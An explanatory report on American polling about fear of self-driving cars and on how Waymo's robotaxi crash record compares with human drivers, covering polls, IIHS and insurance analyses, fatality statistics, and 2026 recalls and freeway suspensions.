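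Fear doesn't predict ridership well, and ridership is also a poor measure of fear because the number of rides depends on how many cars Waymo has. Mass Transit reported that a 2026 recall covered nearly 3,800 of them. If that was roughly the whole fleet, half a million rides a week is about 19 per car per day. The weekly total will rise when Waymo adds cars, even if nobody's opinion changes.

The national share of drivers who are afraid is a poor guide to demand while a company needs only the keenest few per cent of drivers, but it becomes more relevant as the service grows. To give ten times as many rides in the same cities, Waymo would need five million weekly customers, or about 21% of local drivers. That is well above the 13% who would trust the car, so Waymo would have to reassure people who are now unsure or afraid, or persuade them to ride anyway.

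## What other polls of 2026 show

AAA has no known figure for 2026, so other pollsters are the best guide to what Americans think of self-driving cars now. In polls taken between February and May 2026, just over half of Americans said they would refuse a ride, a little over 70% would be uncomfortable taking one, and 81% were concerned about sharing the road with the cars. These figures differ mostly because the pollsters asked different questions.

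### Who asked, and who paid

Pew Research Center is a non-profit organisation. YouGov and DHM Research sell surveys, but neither named a client for its poll on driverless cars. DHM Research's *Future of Transportation* is a blog post. J.D. Power sells research to carmakers, lenders and insurers, and produces its Mobility Confidence Index with a consortium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). More than 25 carmakers, insurers, suppliers and research organisations have supported that consortium.

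Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobby group, paid for the poll that produced the 81% figure. AI Online (2026) carries the group's press release, in which it calls on Congress to include minimum safety standards for self-driving vehicles in a transport bill. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports a poll by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report. The table sorts the main results by question and adds AAA's latest figure for fear of self-driving cars.

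| Subject | Answer | Share | Poll | People asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fear | Afraid to ride | 61% | AAA, January 2025 | 888 drivers |
| Worry | Very or somewhat worried about the use of driverless cars | 69% | YouGov, 1–5 May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens |
| Concern | Concerned about sharing the road with them | 81% | Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 4–8 March 2026 | 2,023 adults |
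| Comfort | Not too or not at all comfortable riding | 71% | Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US adults |
| Comfort | Not too or not at all comfortable riding | 74% | DHM Research, 2–9 April 2026 | 666 adults |
| Safety | Would feel unsafe as a passenger | 61% | YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens |
| Riding | Would not want to ride | 55% | YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens |
| Riding | Not willing to use a robotaxi | 53% | Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, March 2026 | 2,081 people |
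| Regulation | Want more regulation | 71% | YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens |
| Permission | Oppose driverless taxis in their own town | 51% | YouGov, May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens |

DHM Research and YouGov report almost the same margin of error, 3.8 and 3.9 points, although YouGov interviewed about 450 more people. DHM's figure is the margin for a simple random sample of 666, while YouGov's allows for weighting. YouGov's weights average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.89, so the design effect is 1 + 0.89², or about 1.8, which widens the margin from 2.9 points to 3.9. YouGov's margin doesn't cover any error from using a panel of volunteers.

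### Different questions, same people

YouGov's May survey is the best evidence of how question wording affects the results. In it, 71% of respondents wanted more regulation, 61% would feel unsafe as passengers and 51% opposed driverless taxis where they live. Neither sampling nor the news can explain these differences, because the same 1,112 people answered every question within five days.

These answers are compatible. At least 20% of respondents wanted stricter regulation but didn't oppose local driverless taxis (71 minus 51), and at least 6% would feel unsafe in a driverless car but hadn't ruled out a ride (61 minus 55). The actual shares could be much higher, but a poll on regulation can't be used to measure fear.

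YouGov also asked which was currently safer to ride in, a driverless car or one driven by an average person. Respondents chose the average person by 65% to 7%, and chose a car they drove themselves over a driverless one by 72% to 8%. But only 34% thought widespread use of driverless cars would increase deaths and injuries on the roads, while 21% expected a decrease and 29% weren't sure. So at least three in ten thought a human driver was safer today but didn't expect driverless cars to make the roads more dangerous. Some of them probably expect the technology to improve. When asked which would be safer in 50 years, 34% of respondents chose the human driver and 30% the driverless car.

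Some of the unease has nothing to do with automation, since 26% would feel unsafe as pedestrians in a city without driverless cars, compared with 62% in a city with them. The gap is wider for passengers: 61% would feel unsafe in a driverless car and 12% in a car with a human driver. YouGov's *Transportation* (2026) surveyed 2,149 US citizens from 28 August to 3 September, and 75% rated driving a car as safe compared with other ways of getting around. The question also covered walking, cycling, buses and trains, but not self-driving cars.

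Worry about driverless cars can also be about jobs. When asked in May to pick the disadvantages of a driverless taxi, 59% of people chose technical malfunctions and the same share chose job losses for human drivers. Someone who feels safe in a robotaxi might still be "worried" about its use, which may be one reason the figure for worry was higher than the figure for feeling unsafe. The most popular advantage was having nobody to tip (45%), while only 17% picked fewer accidents.

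YouGov's scales separate mild unease from firm refusal, which AAA's single answer "afraid" does not. In May, about a third of Americans chose the most negative answer to each of four YouGov questions: 33% were very worried, 32% would feel very unsafe as passengers, 33% definitely would not want to ride and 30% strongly opposed local driverless taxis. DHM Research found that a larger share, 44%, were "not at all comfortable" riding, perhaps because admitting discomfort is a weaker commitment than refusing a ride.

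In YouGov's survey, 75% of women and 63% of men were worried, as were 81% of people aged 65 or over and 60% of those under 30. The gap between men and women was smaller than the 20 points in AAA's April 2018 survey, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to show that it has shrunk. Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried, at 67% and 69%.

### Comfort and J.D. Power's index

Pew and DHM Research got similar results from nearly the same question, although Pew has a probability-based panel and DHM interviewed only 666 people. J.D. Power's result is close to both. In its online survey of 2,898 vehicle owners in April 2026, fewer than one in four were comfortable riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 23% who were at least somewhat comfortable in Pew's survey.

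The Mobility Confidence Index stood at 39 on a 100-point scale. J.D. Power combines seven measures into this score, including attitudes to self-driving public transport and commercial vehicles, to testing, and to buying a self-driving car, so it isn't the percentage of people who are comfortable. The highest of the seven was 46, for goods delivered by self-driving commercial vehicles. Many of those goods would travel by self-driving semi-truck, but only 16% of owners were comfortable sharing the road with one.

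High trust in a self-driving vehicle also varied by task, from 54% for collecting food to 31% for transporting children. The 31% is higher than the share who were comfortable riding in one themselves. Few parents would trust a car with their children but not with themselves, so J.D. Power probably set a lower threshold for "high trust" than for "comfortable".

J.D. Power surveyed only vehicle owners, and 30% of them saw no value in self-driving vehicles at any stage of their lives. People without a car might have answered differently, since they already depend on someone else for every ride.

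### Would people ride?

The polls' results are closest on whether people would ride in a self-driving car. Polls by AAA and Marist in 2025, the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report in March 2026 (53%) and YouGov in May 2026 found that between 53% and 56% of people would not. That range is unusually narrow for four pollsters, and their wording varied a good deal. Marist asked 1,542 adults how likely they would be to try a service "such as Waymo" if it was available to them, while YouGov asked whether people would "personally want to ride" in a driverless car and named no company. All four figures are below the 61% who told AAA they were afraid.

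In its account of the March poll, hi-tech.ua describes a further 26% who would not consider a robotaxi under any circumstances. Adding them to the 53% would put refusal at 79%, far above every other poll, so the 26% more likely comes from a separate question or is part of the 53%.

Many more people respond negatively to robotaxis when asked to choose between one and a human driver. In an undated survey of 1,002 US adults, YouGov found that 53% would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances, but 78% would pick a human driver at the same price and convenience. So at least a quarter of respondents preferred a human driver but did not rule out a driverless taxi. They are potential robotaxi customers, who might choose one for a lower price or a shorter wait.

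### Polls from campaigners

Organisations that want stricter rules paid for several of the 2026 polls, and their results are higher, partly because of the questions they asked. In the Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety poll, 81% of people were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars. But 83% were concerned about sharing it with large trucks in general, so most people will express "concern" about almost anything big or unfamiliar on the road. The share who were very concerned is more informative. It was 54% for driverless trucks, compared with 39% for large trucks in general.

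AI Online reports support for each demand for regulation twice, once among all respondents and once among "those with a stated position". Support for making companies report crashes is 78% by the first measure and 93% by the second. These figures imply that about 16% of respondents took no position and only about 6% were opposed. Leaving out the undecided is legitimate, but readers could easily mistake the 93% for a share of the public.

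The Texas poll of June 2026 came from Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States (SAVE-US), which campaigns for stricter standards. SAVE-US polled people in Austin, Dallas and Houston, so the results don't cover the rest of the state. *Poll* (2026), by the Dallas television station FOX 4, reports that Texans "support the idea of self-driving vehicles" but doesn't give the percentage who do, the sample size or the interview dates.

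| Answer | Austin | Dallas | Houston |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consider autonomous vehicles safe | 36% | 25% | 22% |
| Think Tesla should not operate its Robotaxi service | 73% | 60% | 65% |

Between 80% and 83% of respondents wanted companies to report all collisions to the government, and between 72% and 79% wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. Texas law is less strict. A 2025 act requires companies to get the state's authorisation but lets them certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the requirements.

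People in Austin were the most likely to consider the vehicles safe but also the most opposed to Tesla's service. They evidently judge companies separately, which a national question about "driverless cars" can't show. SAVE-US also has a national poll, in which 61% of voters said autonomous vehicles were not safe today, according to CBT News' *Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere (SAVE-US) launches national effort to put safety first*.

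An Illinois poll shows how much a campaigner's questions can change people's opinions in a few minutes. Capitol Fax's *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (2026) covers polls from ABATE, a motorcyclists' group, and the Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers. In one of them, the share of respondents with a very unfavourable view of driverless taxis rose from 22% to 35% after they heard that certain safety rules were not yet in place. That 13-point rise is larger than the rise in fear AAA measured after the crashes of 2018, though the questions were different. It suggests that many people's opinions are easily changed, and a pollster who described the cars' safety benefits might well have made respondents more favourable.

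The demand for regulation also appears in polling by YouGov, which had no bill to promote. In its poll, 71% of respondents wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less. The campaigners' figures for particular rules are mostly a few points higher, perhaps because a rule about reporting crashes sounds reasonable and their questions mentioned no cost.

### The United States and other countries

Americans are less comfortable than average with riding in a driverless car, according to the International Social Survey Programme, an academic collaboration that asks the same questions in many countries. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reported the survey's results for 29 countries in October. The survey asked, "How comfortable would you be being transported in a driverless car?" on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted answers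 of 0 to 3 as uncomfortable. On average across the countries, 57% of people were uncomfortable. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most, and people in the Philippines were the least comfortable.

The 57% is not directly comparable with Pew's 71%. Someone who answered 4, slightly below the middle of the scale, would fall into the researchers' middle group, but would probably have chosen "not too comfortable" on Pew's scale, which had no neutral point. The dates also differ. The American result is older than its October publication date suggests, because NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, collected the answers in 2024. Fieldwork elsewhere ran from late 2022 to early 2026.

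Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI, with the rest between people in the same country. Country averages can still differ a lot. The researchers used a multilevel logistic model, which works in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of people who are uncomfortable to people who aren't. The variance between individuals in such a model is conventionally π² ÷ 3, or about 3.29. If countries account for 6% of the total, the variance between them is 3.29 × 0.06 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.21, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.46. One standard deviation on either side of 57% is a range from about 46% to 68%, and roughly a third of countries would lie outside it.

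Neither Britain nor China is among the 29 countries. YouGov's eight-country study of November 2026 includes Britain and found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. AAA's 73% is a separate figure, for American drivers in April 2018. In the Texas poll, also, 73% of Austin respondents wanted Tesla's service stopped. FOX 4 published that result on 19 June 2026, so a search for "73%", "self-driving" and "June 2026" could easily lead to it.

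Jervis (2026) reported in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that Britons' biggest fear about driverless cars is job losses. Some of the British 73% may therefore be uneasy about the economy rather than about getting into the car.

YouGov put the same questions about driverless taxis to 1,000 British adults as to the 1,002 Americans. It found that 79% of Britons had little or no trust in the taxis, compared with 74% of Americans, and 59% would not take one under any circumstances, compared with 53%. Given the same price and convenience, 85% of Britons and 78% of Americans would choose a human driver. Britons are probably somewhat warier, since all three gaps run in the same direction, but the gaps are only five to seven points and opinion in the two countries is very similar.

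### Which way opinion is moving

In these polls, more Americans are negative than positive about self-driving cars, but the results differ on whether that is changing. J.D. Power's index rose from 37 in 2023 to 39 in 2024 and was still 39 in 2026. YouGov's figures have improved slightly. Its *Americans warm to driverless cars, though skepticism remains* reported an earlier survey in which 65% would have felt unsafe as passengers, compared with 61% in May 2026. The shares who would feel unsafe as drivers or pedestrians in a city with driverless cars also fell, by three and four points respectively. If both surveys had a margin of error of about 4 points, the margin on each change is more than 5 points, so these falls could be due to chance. Each survey asked the same people all three questions, so the three falls aren't separate pieces of evidence.

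Gallup's figures have moved the other way over a longer period. In October 2025, 13% of Americans thought roads would be safest with only driverless cars, down from 18% in 2018, the Miami Herald reported. Another 6% preferred mostly driverless cars, but 58% wanted all or most vehicles to have human drivers, according to Gallup. The decline is more striking if the 2018 figure comes from the poll Gallup conducted weeks after the Tempe crash, when confidence was probably unusually low.

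These results can be reconciled if confidence fell for several years after 2018 and has recovered a little since. AAA's panel surveys, which began in 2020, roughly fit that pattern, with fear highest in 2023 and lower by 2025. The fall in comfort that the AAA Foundation measured between 2019 and 2025 also roughly fits. The evidence for the recovery is weaker than for the decline, because J.D. Power found no recovery between 2024 and 2026 and the changes in YouGov's and AAA's latest figures are within their margins of error.

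News headlines make the recovery sound firmer. In a Scripps News headline, Broderick reported that more Americans were open to robotaxis but did not name a pollster. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports greater acceptance in cities where Waymo operates than in cities without it, which doesn't show that acceptance has grown over time. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that during 2026 the public's impression of Waymo declined while more people considered using it.

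People's knowledge and expectations of self-driving cars have changed more clearly than their comfort with them. J.D. Power found that 58% of vehicle owners could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024. In DHM Research's polls, the share expecting driverless technology to be commonplace within 20 years rose from 54% in 2016 to 62% in 2026. In YouGov's poll, 38% of respondents thought driverless cars had become safer over the past five years, while 22% thought they had become less safe. Bryan Reimer, an MIT research scientist who worked with J.D. Power on the index, said that consumers were learning more about these vehicles but "not yet becoming more confident in them".

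## Whether the crash record justifies the fear

On city streets, Waymo's robotaxis injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do, so their record gives little reason to be afraid of riding in one there. The evidence on deaths is weaker, and there is almost no evidence about other companies' cars. The drivers AAA surveyed by phone in April 2018 had no such record to consider, because Waymo opened its driverless service to the public only in 2020.

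### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company's main result, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), is that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing an injury than comparable human drivers would have had. The table gives approximate crash counts, some calculated from the percentages Waymo publishes.

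| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The "expected" column is the human benchmark, and the result depends on how Waymo builds it. Its researchers start with police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, which excludes freeways. They then divide the number of vehicles that crashed by the miles people drove on those roads. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. They also give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since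 busy central streets have more crashes than quiet suburbs.

Waymo's count includes every crash in which anyone alleged an injury, whoever was at fault. US law requires the company to report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator.

Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77, which is corrected for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate is about 2.56, and Waymo's is still 74% lower. The airbag comparison, which has no such correction, also puts Waymo's rate 82% lower.

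The weighting by neighbourhood matters more, particularly in San Francisco. Waymo's own injury rate is similar everywhere, between 0.5 and 0.9 per million miles, but its benchmark for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. More than half of the 1,024 expected crashes come from San Francisco. A study by the IIHS, discussed below, put the human rate for the wider San Francisco urban area at only 1.27. That rate should be lower, because it omits unreported crashes and includes many suburbs, but a fivefold gap is large. Replacing Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the lower rate, corrected for unreported crashes, would give an overall reduction of about 71%, so the reduction is large even though its exact size is debatable.

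Airbags went off in Waymos 95% less often than in human-driven cars. This is probably the most relevant outcome for someone deciding whether to ride in one. The injury figures also cover people in other vehicles and on the pavement, but AAA asked drivers about their fear of riding.

### An outside check

Insurers pay for crashes, so they have a reason to want an accurate count. The IIHS, which they fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), unrelated to the Los Angeles survey report of the same name, relies on Waymo's mileage but accounts for unreported crashes differently. It removes trivial crashes from the robotaxi count instead of adding estimated crashes to the human count.

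They began with 977 incidents that self-driving companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. After discarding those that weren't on public roads, weren't really crashes or happened while a person was driving, they had 736 left. They read the description of each and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on the side. Only 159 met that standard, including doubtful cases, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver.

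The 64 crashes happened in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had a rate of 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistencies in what people report to the police might explain the San Francisco figure. Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in that city, which supports this explanation. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but it was based on just two crashes.

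In rear-end collisions between two vehicles, another driver hit a Waymo 13 times and a Waymo hit the car in front twice. Waymo's cars may still be rear-ended less often per mile than cars driven by humans. Their estimated rate was 40% lower, but the confidence interval just includes no difference.

Teoh and colleagues also found a bias that favours the robotaxis. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed, and an empty car has no passenger to injure. Based on their figures, if crashes with empty Waymos had hurt people as often as crashes with occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 66% instead of 75%. This estimate counts crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both humans and Waymo. Empty cars therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

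Insurance claims are a different kind of check because they don't depend on police reports. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars, according to a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was limited to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than older ones. The IIHS result is better evidence because Waymo helped produce this study, but three methods with different weaknesses have produced similar results.

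### What the figures leave out

These results cover only Waymo, so they don't show whether a newcomer's robotaxis are safe. Other operators have to report crashes but not mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how common crashes are for Waymo's competitors.

Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, where the company has driven too little for a separate analysis. None of the five areas in the comparison (Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta) gets much snow. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. AAA asked about fully self-driving vehicles in general, so a driver who pictured one on an icy mountain road was afraid of something that no crash record yet covers.

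The software keeps changing too. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher who worked on J.D. Power's index, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from past driving. Waymo pools nearly all of its driverless miles because smaller samples would be less precise. Pooling could hide a recent decline in safety, although the fleet has grown so quickly that recent driving makes up much of the total.

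Driver assistance systems such as Autopilot still depend on an attentive human, so Waymo's results are also not evidence that those systems are safe, nor is a fatal crash on Autopilot evidence against Waymo.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Most people who fear self-driving cars are presumably more worried about being killed than about a minor injury. But deaths are so rare per mile that even a dangerous fleet could drive a long way without one.

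Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. If deaths happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Setting this chance to 0.05 gives *n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r*, or about 3 ÷ *r*. For *r*, Kalra and Paddock used the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

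More recent rates change the answer only slightly. NHTSA's early estimates of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025 give about 250 million and 283 million miles, respectively.

Waymo's 271 million miles is close to all of these, but the company isn't close to passing the test, because the formula applies only to a fleet with no deaths and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, was hit by another vehicle and died.

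Neither crash looks like the Waymo robotaxi's fault, but a fair comparison has to count both, because the human figures also include blameless drivers.

The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark. It covers rural roads and freeways, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its own vehicles' crashes. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing a fleet's rate per vehicle with a national rate per crash would therefore make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

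Teoh and colleagues collected data that allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers in the cities they studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

The next table shows how far a fleet with a given number of fatal crashes must drive before we can be 95% confident that its fatal crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The table stops at three because Waymo recorded three crashes in the "serious injury or worse" category, which includes deaths.

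| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

With two fatal crashes and the fairer benchmark, Waymo would have needed 286 million miles, slightly more than it had driven by June. It drives millions of miles a week, so it probably met that requirement over the summer, unless there were more fatal crashes. One more would raise the requirement to 352 million miles, which could overturn the result. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

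Other evidence suggests the cars probably do prevent deaths. Serious crashes are much more common than fatal ones, and Waymo had three where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small number, the reduction is probably at least 85%. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because Waymo was simulating its own product, these results deserve less weight than the miles on real roads.

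A smaller advantage would be far harder to demonstrate. Even with the higher benchmark, a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need roughly 6.5 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it. Waymo's competitors have driven fewer miles and their cars may not be as good, so they are unlikely to settle the question of deaths soon.

### Closed freeways, school buses and police

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The department called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides across the country, though it kept testing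 on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

It was the second such pause that year. SFist (2026) reported that in May Waymo took its cars off freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because they had trouble with construction zones. A day earlier, it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some cars drove into flooded areas. The company recalled about 4,000 robotaxis over 13 incidents in closed construction zones. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, this was the fleet's sixth recall. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, but the trouble with construction zones recurred.

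Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One is for driving in closed freeway lanes, which happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. At the end of the month, its only fix was to stay off freeways.

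The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

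Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA was examining nearly 3,000 Waymos after the company's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Waymo released a software update in late 2025 to stop this, but most of the violations came afterwards. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

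None of this contradicts the 82%. The comparison excludes the roads where the freeway incidents happened, and passing a school bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash. The incidents matter because crash statistics are slow to show rare, dangerous behavior. A robotaxi could pass hundreds of stopped school buses without raising its injury rate before a child stepped out in front of the car.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into roadworks, but nobody seems to have published a rate per mile for either error, so how robotaxis compare is unknown. More troubling, Waymo twice believed it had corrected a fault, and the cars kept doing the same thing. That gives drivers some reason to wait and see when they hear that a problem has been fixed.

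A flaw in shared software can affect 4,488 cars on the same day, whereas a person who misreads a closure sign makes one mistake. A successful repair also reaches every car, which is impossible with human drivers. The fleet's future record is therefore harder to predict from its past than that of a large population of independent drivers.

### How safe people want the cars to be

Even someone who accepts Waymo's figures might reasonably question the human benchmark, which is an average that includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it means driving better than people actually do, not as well as a person could. A sober, attentive driver has to decide whether the robotaxi is safer than their own driving, and most people think they drive well.

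In AAA's survey of December 2017, 73% of US drivers considered themselves better than average. (The match with the 73% who were afraid four months later is a coincidence.) For *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (2019), Michael Nees surveyed US drivers online about how safely they drove, how safely other people drove, and how safe a self-driving car would have to be. Most rated themselves safer than others. Nearly all would have been dissatisfied with a car only slightly safer than the average driver, and most wanted it to be safer than they rated themselves before they would feel reasonably safe riding in it, buy one or allow it on public roads.

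Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan tested this on a larger scale in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), using three studies with 4,566 participants in total. They published their plans before collecting the data. People's confidence in their own driving and general reluctance to rely on algorithms made them unwilling to use self-driving cars unless the cars met an extremely high safety standard. Both tendencies were hard to change.

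A minority of bad drivers can raise the average crash risk enough that 73% of drivers are safer than average. Suppose 73 drivers in every 100 have 0.6 times the average crash risk and the other 27 have about 2.1 times, which averages out to 1. For those 73 people, a robotaxi with 10% fewer crashes than average would be 50% riskier than driving themselves, and they would be right to refuse it.

Waymo's advantage is too large for that argument to apply to many drivers. With 82% fewer injury crashes, Waymo has 0.18 times the average risk, less than a third of the risk for the careful drivers in this example. A driver would have to be more than five times as safe as average to do better. Some drivers may be that safe, but far fewer than 73% can be.

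*How safe is safe enough for self-driving vehicles?* (2019), by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, surveyed 499 people on whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk, attributed to either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerated as widely. Half of the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about a hundred times lower than the existing level.

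Waymo's injury record is about 5.6 times as safe as its human benchmark, which already meets the lower standard. It falls far short of a hundredfold improvement, but perhaps no car that shares the road with human drivers could achieve one, because other people would still run into it. Nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data are between the front of one vehicle and the rear of another. Reimer also thinks the standard should rise as the service grows, and he told Sataua that if robotaxis are to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer".

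### Lives lost by waiting, and reasons to wait

Critics of this standard argue that it kills people. In a statement reproduced in CDOT's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained that people had expected self-driving cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the deaths caused by human drivers. Waymo cites a RAND study that compared releasing cars only marginally safer than humans with waiting years for much safer ones. In the study's model, releasing the marginally safer cars early prevented more harm.

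Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles. If robotaxis took over 1% of those miles and had half that death rate, they would prevent roughly 190 deaths a year. Each year of delay would mean about that many more deaths, or a higher number if the cars were as good at preventing deaths as Waymo's seem to be at preventing injuries.

So far the harm must have been small. Waymo's total driverless mileage is less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year, and human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Nervous passengers also aren't limiting the service at present, since Waymo fills the cars it has. The argument has more force against a regulator or voter who would keep safe robotaxis out of a city than against an individual who would rather not ride in one.

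Teoh and colleagues note that extra traffic could cancel some of the benefit, because robotaxis drive around empty and might draw passengers from buses. But with injury crashes 82% less frequent, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injuries increased. That calculation doesn't apply to bus journeys, which are already very safe.

One reason for caution is that the evidence comes partly from the companies themselves. Waymo chooses to publish its mileage, and anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis, which is much better than a bare percentage in a press release. Its competitors are less open. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, NHTSA found that the company had failed to report the crash fully. In 2018, Uber was testing a Volvo on public roads in Tempe with the car's own emergency braking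 switched off. Someone who remembers either case can reasonably discount a company's assurances.

Caution was also the better-supported position in April 2018, when no company had driven enough miles to calculate a meaningful injury rate. In late 2026, a driver would still have good reason to be afraid of riding in a self-driving car on a freeway, or in a robotaxi from a company that doesn't publish its mileage, but much less reason to fear riding in a Waymo on the streets of Phoenix.

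Better reporting would narrow that gap in knowledge. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. They spent much of their study removing duplicate records and reading crash descriptions one at a time, and they don't think anyone can keep doing that as the fleets grow.
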